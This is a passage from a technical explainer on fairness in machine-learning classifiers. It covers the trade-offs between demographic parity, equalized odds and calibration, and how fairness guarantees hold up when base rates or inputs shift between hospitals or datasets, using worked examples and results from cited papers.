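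In practice $A$ and $E$ are separate variables, often correlated, and both requirements apply at once. Suppose two hospitals have the same base rates, 50% for group 0 and 30% for group 1, and the flag works as before. The only difference is that group 0 makes up 80% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second. A raised flag is right 77% of the time at the first hospital and 67% at the second, so the flag alone is not predictively invariant. Adding the group to the representation fixes this, because a flagged member of group 0 has an 80% chance of being positive at either hospital, and a flagged member of group 1 has a 63% chance. But the representation now reveals everyone's group, and achieving demographic parity through $Z \perp A$ requires removing that information.

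No other representation would satisfy both requirements. If a representation has the same distribution for both groups within each hospital, it also has the same distribution at both hospitals, because the hospitals differ only in their mix of groups. If each value of the representation also implied the same chance of a positive label at both hospitals, the hospitals would have the same overall share of positives, but their shares are 46% and 34%.

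## How much accuracy must parity cost when base rates differ?

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies parity must make some mistakes, even within a single environment. In environment 1 of the running example, the base rates are 50% and 30%. A classifier that makes no mistakes accepts exactly those shares, so it has a parity gap of 20 percentage points. The difference in base rates sets a minimum on how many mistakes a classifier must make to close the gap.

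### A lower bound on the errors

In group $a$, let $p_a$ be the base rate, $s_a$ the positive prediction rate and $e_a$ the error rate. False positives push $s_a$ above $p_a$ and false negatives pull it below, so the two rates cannot differ by more than the share of people the classifier gets wrong:

$$|s_a - p_a| \le e_a$$

If half of a group is positive and the classifier accepts 40%, for example, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The triangle inequality then connects the two groups:

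$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - s_0| + |s_0 - s_1| + |s_1 - p_1| \;\le\; e_0 + |s_0 - s_1| + e_1$$

Under demographic parity the term $|s_0 - s_1|$ is zero, so the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference. The usual references for this bound are *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so a better algorithm or a larger dataset cannot lower the bound. If a classifier only narrows the parity gap, its error rates must sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap.

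The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the error rates, not for the increase that parity causes. In environment 1 of the running example, the flag's error rates already sum to 40 points without parity, twice the bound of 20. The bound doesn't constrain a classifier that inaccurate, so it matters mainly where prediction would otherwise be very good.

It also doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. All 20 points of error could fall on one group. If that group makes up 5% of the population, overall accuracy drops by only one point, and a developer who watches only the overall figure will hardly notice. Zhao and Gordon point this out.

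Finally, a classifier may be unable to reach the bound. Zhao and Gordon show that the bound is tight in the extreme case where everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative. A classifier that accepts everybody is then always right about one group and always wrong about the other. With less extreme base rates, reaching the bound requires that the mistakes within each group be all false positives or all false negatives. A classifier that knew everyone's group and true label could reach it by accepting all the positives and then enough negatives from group 1 to bring that group's rate up to 50%. The flag makes both kinds of mistake, so no rule that relies on it can reach the bound.

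This analysis counts any prediction that differs from the label as an error. If the labels reflect past prejudice, some of those predictions may be correct.

### What parity costs in the running example

In environment 1, the flag is up for 500 of every 1,000 people in group 0 and 380 of every 1,000 in group 1. There are two simple ways to close this 12-percentage-point gap.

The developer can accept 120 more people from group 1. They have to come from the 620 whose flag is down, of whom 60 are positive, and the classifier cannot distinguish those 60 from the other 560. Accepting 19.4% of the 620 at random adds about 12 correct acceptances and 108 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy in group 1 from 80% to 70.3%.

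Alternatively, the developer can reject 120 of the 500 flagged people in group 0. About 96 of those 120 are positive, so accuracy in that group falls to 72.8%.

| Rule in environment 1 | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, group 1 | Parity gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the flag | 80% | 80% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Also accept 19.4% of the unflagged in group 1 | 80% | 70.3% | 0 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
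| Reject 24% of the flagged in group 0 | 72.8% | 80% | 0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Reject everyone | 50% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the groups are the same size, accepting fewer members of group 0 achieves parity with the smallest loss of overall accuracy, 3.6 points. If group 1 is less than about 43% of the population, accepting more of its members loses less accuracy. An algorithm that minimizes overall error will therefore tend to reduce accuracy in the smaller group, because that group's errors count less in the average.

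Both of these rules treat people with the same flag differently depending on their group, so the classifier has to know the group. If the law forbids that, the classifier can only choose one acceptance rate for all flagged people and one for all unflagged people. Flags are more common in group 0, so the groups' acceptance rates match only if these two rates are equal. The best such rule rejects everyone and is right 60% of the time, so parity lowers accuracy by 20 points instead of 3.6.

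McNamara and colleagues call a closely related loss the "cost of mistrust". It is the extra loss from removing group information from the data first, compared with solving the fair classification problem directly. They argue that removing this information solves a different problem, in which the recipient of the data can't be trusted with the sensitive attribute. It limits how unfair any later use of the cleaned data can be. A developer who trusts the recipient would incur the extra loss for protection that isn't needed.

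### Equal error rates fix the size of the parity gap

The first two remedies in the table close the parity gap but open gaps in the true and false positive rates. That is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups. It accepts a share TPR of a group's positives and a share FPR of its negatives, so

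$$s_a = \mathrm{TPR}\, p_a + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1 - p_a) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\, p_a$$

Subtracting one group from the other gives the parity gap:

$$|s_0 - s_1| = |\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}| \cdot |p_0 - p_1|$$

For the flag this is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The first factor is at most 1, so a classifier with equal error rates has a parity gap no larger than the difference in base rates. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this bound in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. The gap is strictly smaller unless the classifier is perfect. McNamara (2019) calls this effect "partially equalized outcomes" in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*.

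Under class-conditional invariance, the lower bound on the errors reaches zero only for a perfect classifier. Substituting the formula for the parity gap into the bound gives a minimum of $|p_0 - p_1|\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR})$ for a classifier better than guessing, which is 8 points for the flag. Zhao, Coston and colleagues also conclude that the bound vanishes for representations with this invariance, which is a little too strong. The invariance does remove the conflict with perfect accuracy, because a classifier that makes no mistakes satisfies equalized odds even when differing base rates make it fail parity.

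If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. When base rates differ, the classifier can therefore also satisfy parity only if TPR equals FPR. It then accepts positives and negatives at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the label, as when it rejects everyone or decides by coin toss. The same argument applies to representations. If $Z$ is both marginally and class-conditionally invariant between two groups with different base rates, $Z$ is independent of $Y$, and no later model can use it to predict $Y$.

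### Every pair of criteria conflicts

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive this result and those for the other two pairs of criteria. They apply the criteria to a score between 0 and 1. Demographic parity then means that the score has the same distribution in both groups, and equalized odds means that this holds within each class.

Parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Under sufficiency, the chance of a positive label depends only on the score, and averaging that chance over a group gives the group's base rate. Under parity, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so these averages, and therefore the base rates, must be equal.

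Equalized odds and sufficiency can both hold only for a perfect score. Take a calibrated score, and let $m_1$ be the average score of positives and $m_0$ that of negatives, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

$$p_a = m_0 + p_a\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives $m_1 - m_0 = 1$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must score 1 and every negative 0.

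This last pair was at the center of a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true of the same imperfect score when the groups reoffend at different rates.

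The paper's title comes from a broader result, that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola map each group's data distribution to a vector, so that different distributions always get different vectors. A criterion that compares an average between groups, such as the positive prediction rate, corresponds to a direction, and it holds if the difference between the two groups' vectors has no component in that direction. A finite checklist covers only finitely many directions, and the difference can have no component in any of them. The groups then meet every criterion on the list, but the direction of the difference gives another criterion that they violate. Adding it to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument applies to the longer list. The result holds even when base rates are equal.

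The theorem shows only that the groups' data differ, and any two real groups differ in something. The criterion outside the list may compare a quantity that no decision depends on, and Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether it matters depends on the application. The theorem also applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. In the running example, the only input is a flag, so checking whether it goes up equally often in both groups covers every criterion of this type.

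On real data, a short list of criteria can cover much of the difference between groups. In a US census dataset, 12 general-purpose criteria, chosen without looking at how the groups differ, were enough to leave only 10% of the squared difference between men and women. The same reduction took 2 criteria on COMPAS and 30 on Californian census data with white and non-white respondents. A single criterion built from the observed difference left no difference distinguishable from noise.

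### How much signal a little unfairness buys

Since parity and equalized odds together destroy all signal, a useful classifier has to violate at least one of them. Matsui Smola and Smola work out by how much. For yes-or-no decisions, let $\varepsilon$ be the parity gap and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Splitting the parity gap into its parts gives

$$s_0 - s_1 = p_0\,(\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1) + (1 - p_0)(\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1) + (p_0 - p_1)(\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_1)$$

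The first two terms form a weighted average of the gaps in error rates, so together they cannot exceed $\rho$. The signal in group 1 is $\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_1$, and rearranging shows how large it can be. The same works for group 0:

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{FPR}_g| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_0 - p_1|}$$

The flag has $\varepsilon = 0.12$ and $\rho = 0$, which allow a signal of at most 0.6. Its signal is 0.6, so it lies on the frontier, meaning no rule with the same total unfairness can have more signal in either group.

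One way to move down the frontier is to reject a random half of the people regardless of their flag. The true positive rate then falls from 80% to 40% and the false positive rate from 20% to 10%. This halves both the signal and the parity gap and keeps the error rates equal across groups. With groups of equal size, the overall error rises from 20% to 30%. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a lower bound on the error, which in this example is 28% for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds with a parity gap of 6 points.

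There is a limit to how much signal a rule with equal error rates can have. Moving up the frontier past that limit requires unequal error rates, and how unequal they must be depends on the data.

They compared this frontier with existing methods on the two census datasets and COMPAS. Three kinds of encoder that try to remove group information produced classifiers mostly well below the frontier, which means these classifiers lost more signal than their remaining unfairness required. Algebra rules out points above the frontier, so finding none is not evidence for the theorem. A much simpler procedure came close to the frontier. It takes an ordinary model's scores and picks a cutoff at random for each person, with different probabilities for each group. Like the remedies in the running example that lose little accuracy, it needs each person's group at decision time.

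### Tests on seven prediction tasks

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of the two kinds of invariance between groups using five tabular datasets: two on income and occupation, one on credit default, one on violent crime by community, and COMPAS. It also includes two tasks from a collection of chest X-rays: detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and detecting an enlarged heart.

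They controlled the base rates by removing positive examples from the group with the lower rate. They tested each tabular dataset with its natural rates, with equal rates, and with half or three quarters of those positives removed. On the X-rays, they removed half the images of women with the disease. They enforced invariance with fair normalizing flows, a method that models the distribution of each group and reshapes the representation until the distributions roughly coincide. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the method does this. They ran 1,800 tabular runs and 60 X-ray runs across datasets, conditions, strengths and random seeds.

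They report predictive performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the condition with half the positives removed. Each cell lists the AUROC for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order, with both kinds of invariance at the strongest setting.

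| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
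| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch data are the clearest example. The task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, and after the removal, 20% of women and 62% of men have one. Marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap, but AUROC fell by 0.19 and the equalized-odds gap grew sixfold. The average score was 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. When so many more men than women have high-level occupations, the two groups' representations can match overall only if many men with these occupations are represented the same way as women without them.

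Class-conditional invariance barely lowered AUROC and reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03, but it left most of the parity gap, as the formula implies. These results do not depend on the artificial removal. With the natural base rates of 33% and 62%, marginal invariance still gave an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27. Its two error rates summed to 0.70, far above the lower bound of about 0.28.

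More than half of the Dutch loss came from aligning the whole representation, not from parity itself. When Parikh and colleagues left the representation alone and matched only the distribution of final scores for women and men, the parity gap was again about 0.01, but AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalized-odds gap was still 0.26, so parity and equalized odds still conflicted.

In a separate test, classifiers were trained on data with equal base rates in both groups, then evaluated on data where the rates differed by increasing amounts. With marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, so the parity guarantee did not hold. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds guarantee held, with the gap going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32, ending higher than under marginal invariance.

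### Results that fit less well

Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance between groups is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness, and that there is no reason to prefer marginal invariance. Their X-ray results are less negative. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by about 0.01 and roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, which it also narrowed on COMPAS.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which rule out an equalized-odds gap of zero for an informative classifier with exact parity but allow a gap narrower than the one ordinary training produces. The formula for the parity gap suggests why the equalized-odds gap narrowed on the X-rays. With equal error rates, the parity gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates, which was about 10 points for edema and 7.5 for an enlarged heart. Ordinary training produced parity gaps of 15 and 13 points, more than the difference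 in disease rates between women and men could explain, so reducing the parity gap at first also brought the error rates closer together. On the Dutch data, the ordinary classifier already had nearly equal error rates, so reducing the parity gap could only make them less equal. This explanation does not fit the results on Adult, where the ordinary parity gap of 40 points was well above the base-rate difference of 25, yet marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap.

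The results also depend on the cutoff. The figures in the table use the cutoff that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. With an ordinary cutoff of 0.5, marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult, the gap shrank from 0.39 to 0.06. Parikh and colleagues attribute such cases to classifiers that predict few positives at that cutoff, which leaves little room for any gap.

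The invariance was also not exact. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to guess the group from the representation. After marginal alignment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data, which is close to guessing, but 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. The accuracy loss on the X-rays was therefore small partly because the alignment was incomplete, and probably also because the groups' base rates differed less.

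The class-conditional results warrant some caution because the separate runs listed in an appendix do not average to the figures in the main table. The three runs on Adult have equalized-odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, while the main table gives 0.08. If the runs are right, the method did worse than ordinary training on Adult. The discrepancy is smaller on Dutch, where the runs have gaps of 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 instead of 0.89. The runs may come from a different configuration, but the paper does not explain the mismatch.

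### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between groups by improving things for the worse-off group or by making them worse for the other, which is called levelling down. In the running example, the method that reaches parity with the smallest loss of accuracy levels down. If the flag is a blood test result, removing it from 24% of the flagged people in group 0 means missing another 96 sick people in every 1,000, without improving diagnosis for anyone in group 1. When a classifier hands out something scarce, such as a fixed number of jobs, the places taken from one group can at least go to the other, but withholding a diagnosis from one patient doesn't help anyone else.

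Equalized odds can lead to the same outcome. Each group has a limit on how high the true positive rate can go at a given false positive rate, and that limit depends on how well the available data predict the label in that group. Both groups must share one pair of rates, so the pair has to be attainable in the group that is harder to predict. Matsui Smola and Smola split each of their three datasets in ten ways and measured how much signal each group lost under exact equalized odds. In all 30 cases, the entire loss came from the group that was easier to predict, whose predictions got worse only to match the other group's.

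*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) contains an older example, using data on law students. The method penalizes differences between the groups' representations. The largest penalty brought the gaps in both predictions and accuracy close to zero, but it also increased the errors. Reporting only the gaps would have made this look like a success.

One defence of levelling down is that the loss may be temporary. If a hospital finds its test less accurate for women and holds the classifier to equal error rates, it has a reason to collect better data on women, because that would now improve results for everybody. The argument depends on someone collecting the data, and until then it is hard to see what women gain. Reports should therefore give each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

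### Limiting group information without removing it

Parikh and colleagues do not recommend leaving the representation unchanged. After ordinary training on the X-rays, a probe could distinguish women from men with an AUROC of 0.98. Enforcing class-conditional invariance lowered this to about 0.6 and reduced diagnostic AUROC by 0.005 or less. Most of the encoded information about sex was therefore unnecessary for the diagnosis, and the classifier could come to rely on it as a shortcut that fails in other environments.

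However, when base rates differ, even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about the group. In environment 1, with groups of equal size, learning that someone is positive raises the chance that they belong to group 0 from 50% to 62.5%. A representation that removes all information about the group must therefore also lose some information about the diagnosis.

They propose keeping as little group information as accurate and fair prediction allows, and the X-ray runs at half strength support this. The table shows marginal invariance at three strengths. The last column gives the difference between women and men in the error in the average score.

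| Task | Strength | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Difference in score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | None | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Edema | 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Edema | 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Enlarged heart | None | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.50 | 0.845 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.95 | 0.840 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.070 |

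Half strength cut the parity gap by more than half and the equalized-odds gap by more than four fifths, while lowering AUROC by 0.003 or 0.004. Raising the strength to 0.95 closed most of the remaining parity gap but widened the equalized-odds gap again. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits earlier studies reported from "removing" group information also came from removing only part of it. In these experiments, a widely used method that trains the network against an adversary trained to predict the group left sex recoverable with an AUROC of about 0.95, even in classifiers with small fairness gaps.

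The compromise has a drawback that AUROC does not measure, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. At half strength, the average edema score was off by 6 more points for one sex than for the other, compared with 1 point after ordinary training. The same score then corresponds to a different risk for women than for men, which may be worse than the gap it replaced if people use the scores as probabilities.

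Class-conditional invariance can also make a representation understate how ill some patients are. A label such as "sick" covers both mild and severe cases. If the sick men are more severely ill on average than the sick women, giving both groups the same distribution of representations means giving some severely ill men the same representations as moderately ill women. The gaps in these tables would not reveal this, because the error rates can still be equal.

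The right strength also depends on the base rates. Half strength worked on the X-rays because it brought the parity gap close to the gap that equal error rates would produce for those patients. That gap would be zero in a hospital where the disease is equally common in women and men.

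## Does fairness reached in the training environments survive in a new one?

A developer makes a classifier fair between two groups using data on patients from particular hospitals and years. Whether it stays fair when used unchanged at a new hospital depends on what differs there and on which fairness criterion the developer enforced, because the same shift can preserve equalized odds but break parity.

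### Which shifts break which criterion

A fixed classifier's acceptance rate for a group depends only on the group's inputs, so the parity gap stays the same in a new environment if each group's input distribution does, however the labels change. True and false positive rates depend on the input distributions of the group's positives and negatives, so the equalized-odds gap stays the same if those distributions do. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, write these conditions as $X \perp E \mid A$ for parity and $X \perp E \mid Y, A$ for equalized odds. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of shift.

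| Shift | What stays fixed | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | $P(X, Y \mid A)$ | Same | Same | Holds |
| Group-specific prevalence | $P(X \mid Y, A)$ | Can change | Same | Can fail |
| Covariate, strict version | $P(Y \mid X, A)$ | Can change | Can change | Holds if the score is the exact probability |
| Concept, with the same inputs | $P(X \mid A)$ | Same | Can change | Can fail |

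"Same" means only that the gap keeps its size, so a classifier with a 20-point gap in training still has a 20-point gap in a new environment.

Suppose a hospital starts to receive more elderly women, but a given scan still implies the same risk for a woman as before. This is covariate shift in the strict sense. The classifier will probably flag more women, which changes the parity gap. If disease is easier to see in the elderly, its true positive rate will also rise for women but stay the same for men. If the hospital instead adopts a stricter definition of the disease, the scans don't change, so the classifier flags the same people and the parity gap stays the same. However, some of those people no longer count as sick, so the error rates change.

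The table omits dependence shift because its definition doesn't determine which fairness criterion survives. The association between group and label changes, but the inputs may or may not change with it. For example, equalized odds survives if more women fall ill and have the usual symptoms, while parity survives if a hospital relabels the same women under new rules.

### When base rates change by group

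Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case in which the base rates change and the inputs, given label and group, do not. That is group-specific prevalence shift under a longer name. A classifier's decision depends only on the input and perhaps the group, so if sick women have the same distribution of inputs at both hospitals, the classifier detects the same share of them at both. For any fixed classifier, with $s$ for training and $t$ for the target,

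$$P^t(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P^s(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

This covers the true positive rate ($y=1$) and the false positive rate ($y=0$) of every group. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds in the training environments therefore satisfies it exactly in the new one, even if it uses a different cutoff for each group.

Parity does not carry over, because a group's positive prediction rate, $s_a = \mathrm{FPR}_a + (\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_a)\,p_a$, includes the base rate. The two error rates stay fixed, so the change is

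$$s_a^t - s_a^s = (\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_a)(p_a^t - p_a^s)$$

In environment 2 of the running example, the base rate of group 1 is 10% instead of 30%. Of every 1,000 members of group 1, 100 are positive, and the flag is up for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 negatives. The plain rule therefore accepts 26% of group 1 and still accepts 50% of group 0. The parity gap has doubled from 12 to 24 points, although the true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20% in both groups. The violation of sufficiency has also grown, because a positive prediction is still right for 80% of those who get one in group 0 but for only 31% in group 1, down from 63%.

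The rules that achieved exact parity in environment 1 fare as follows.

| Rule, fixed in environment 1 | Parity gap, environment 1 | Parity gap, environment 2 | Accuracy in environment 2, group 0 | Accuracy in environment 2, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the flag | 12 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| Also accept 19.4% of the unflagged in group 1 | 0 | 9.7 | 80% | 66.5% |
| Reject 24% of the flagged in group 0 | 0 | 12 | 72.8% | 80% |

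The rule that accepts extra people from group 1 now accepts about 143 of the group's 740 unflagged people, and only 4 of those it accepts are positive. Overall it accepts 40.3% of the group, which leaves a gap of 9.7 points. Its accuracy in the group falls from 70.3% to 66.5% because it misclassifies more than a third of negatives and the group now contains more of them.

The adjusted rule's gap of 9.7 points is still smaller than the plain rule's 24, but the adjustment depends on the base rates in the environment where the developer made it. If group 1's base rate had risen to 50%, matching group 0's, the plain rule would have had no parity gap, while the adjusted rule would have had a gap of 9.7 points in favour of group 1.

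Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is not a defect of particular rules. If a classifier satisfies parity under two sets of base rates, then

$$(p_0^t - p_0^s)(\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_0) = (p_1^t - p_1^s)(\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_1)$$

In the running example the left side is zero, because the base rate of group 0 doesn't change. The right side can be zero only if the true and false positive rates in group 1 are equal. A classifier can thus have parity in both environments by following the flag for group 0 and tossing a coin for everyone in group 1, which nobody would want. (Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity does not drift when both base rates change by the same ratio. Their theorem contradicts this. If both base rates in environment 1 were halved, the flag's parity gap would fall from 12 to 6 points.)

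The argument for equalized odds assumes that the inputs of sick patients don't change when their number does. That assumption could fail if an outbreak also brought people to hospital earlier, with milder symptoms. The argument also applies only to a classifier that nobody retrains. In environment 2, fewer than a third of the flagged people in group 1 are positive, so the most accurate rule rejects the entire group and is correct for 90% of its members. A developer who retrained there for accuracy alone, with the group as an input, would get a true positive rate of zero in group 1 and 80% in the other group.

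### Adjusting the classifier with unlabelled data

Some developers must meet parity in the new environment anyway, for example because a regulator requires it. Asiaee and Aryan propose a procedure for them, TAP-GPPS, which needs the inputs and group memberships of people in the new environment but not their labels.

It begins by estimating the target's base rates. In environment 2 the flag is up for 26% of group 1. The developer knows from training that the flag goes up for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so the base rate $p$ must satisfy $0.2 + 0.6p = 0.26$, which gives 10%. One of its two estimators, black-box shift estimation, does essentially the same calculation with a trained classifier in place of the flag. The other, expectation maximization, starts from a guess at the base rate, corrects everyone's probability to fit the guess, takes the average of the corrected probabilities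 as the next guess, and repeats.

The procedure then corrects the model's probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive label change by the same factor for everyone in a group:

$$\frac{P^t(Y=1 \mid x, a)}{P^t(Y=0 \mid x, a)} = \frac{P^s(Y=1 \mid x, a)}{P^s(Y=0 \mid x, a)} \cdot \frac{p_a^t\,/\,(1-p_a^t)}{p_a^s\,/\,(1-p_a^s)}$$

The correction lowers the probability for a flagged member of group 1 from 63% to 31%. It makes the probabilities accurate but doesn't improve parity. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier would reject all of group 1, and the parity gap would be 50 points.

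The last step enforces parity. For each possible acceptance rate, it finds the cutoff in each group that produces that rate, then picks the rate with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate the error without labels because the true and false positive rates carry over from training and the base rates come from the first step. In environment 2, with groups of equal size, the best common rate is 26%. The classifier accepts every flagged member of group 1 and a random 52% of the flagged members of group 0, and its overall accuracy is 72.8%.

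Asiaee and Aryan tested this on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates were 30% and 50% in training and reversed in the target environment. The equalized-odds gap here is the sum of the differences between the groups in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New cutoffs on the uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
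| TAP-GPPS, expectation maximization | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Cutoffs tuned with target labels | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

Nearly all of the improvement in parity comes from choosing new cutoffs on target data. Correcting the probabilities first lowered the gap by another 0.003, far less than the variation between runs. Parity doesn't depend on labels, so a developer who can see the target's inputs and groups can compute each group's acceptance rate and move the cutoffs until the rates match. The estimated base rates are useful mainly for choosing which common rate to aim for. Equalized odds, unlike parity, would have survived the shift without any adjustment, but moving the cutoffs made the equalized-odds gap about five times as large, whether or not the probabilities were corrected first.

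On Adult, a census dataset on income, the procedure lost more accuracy when the groups' base rates in the target were further apart. With rates of 20% and 25%, it cut the parity gap from 0.149 to 0.004 and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. With rates of 15% and 40%, it cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lost 2.5 points. Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by resampling within each combination of group and label, so the assumption about inputs held by construction. The experiments therefore show that the procedure works when the assumption is true, but they don't test how often that is the case.

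### Bounds on how far fairness can degrade

Often there is no data from the target environment, only a rough idea of how different it could be. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) study how large a given classifier's fairness gap could be in any target within a stated distance of the training data.

Under group-specific prevalence shift, which they call label shift, the answer follows from the drift formula. Let $b_a$ be the most that the base rate of group $a$ could change. For two groups,

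$$\text{gap}^t \;\le\; \text{gap}^s + b_0\,|\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_0| + b_1\,|\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{FPR}_1|$$

Suppose each base rate in the running example could move by up to 20 points from its value in environment 1. The flag's parity gap is 12 points there, so the bound is $12 + 12 + 12 = 36$ points. The gap reaches 36 if group 0's base rate rises to 70% and group 1's falls to 10%. If both base rates fall by 20 points, the gap stays at 12. The bound covers the worst case, so it is pessimistic when the groups' base rates tend to move together, as in an epidemic that hits everyone.

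The factor $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ measures how informative the classifier is. Chen and colleagues point out that a better classifier therefore has a weaker guarantee of parity, since its acceptance rates follow the base rates more closely.

Their bound for covariate shift works with the inputs directly. Let $\omega_a(x)$ be the ratio of the probability of input $x$ in group $a$ in the target to its probability in training. The change in the group's acceptance rate is the covariance, over the training data, between this ratio and the decision. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no decision with acceptance rate $s_a$ has variance $s_a(1-s_a)$, so

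$$\text{gap}^t \;\le\; \text{gap}^s + \sum_a \sqrt{s_a(1-s_a)\,\mathrm{Var}(\omega_a)}$$

For a given change in inputs, a group's term is largest when the classifier accepts half of the group. In the move from environment 1 to environment 2, the formula gives exactly 24 points, because the flag is the only input and fully determines the decision. With thousands of pixels as inputs, the ratio would usually vary so much that the bound would exceed 100 points and rule nothing out.

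Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with data from about 1.6 million people in the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and measured parity between women and men. The inputs differed much more between states than the share of high earners did, so they applied the covariate bound to classifiers moved from one state to another. Within a state, the share of high earners changed more than the inputs did between 2014 and 2018, so they applied the prevalence bound to classifiers moved from one year to another. The prevalence bound overestimated the change in the parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. The covariate bound was useful only for some cutoffs.

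Neither assumption held exactly in these data. When base rates and inputs both change, a developer can't simply add the two bounds, because the second bound would have to start from an unobserved intermediate distribution. Someone also has to supply the limits $b_a$, and for a new hospital in another country, that may be as hard as predicting the gap itself.

### Guarantees when the mix of groups changes

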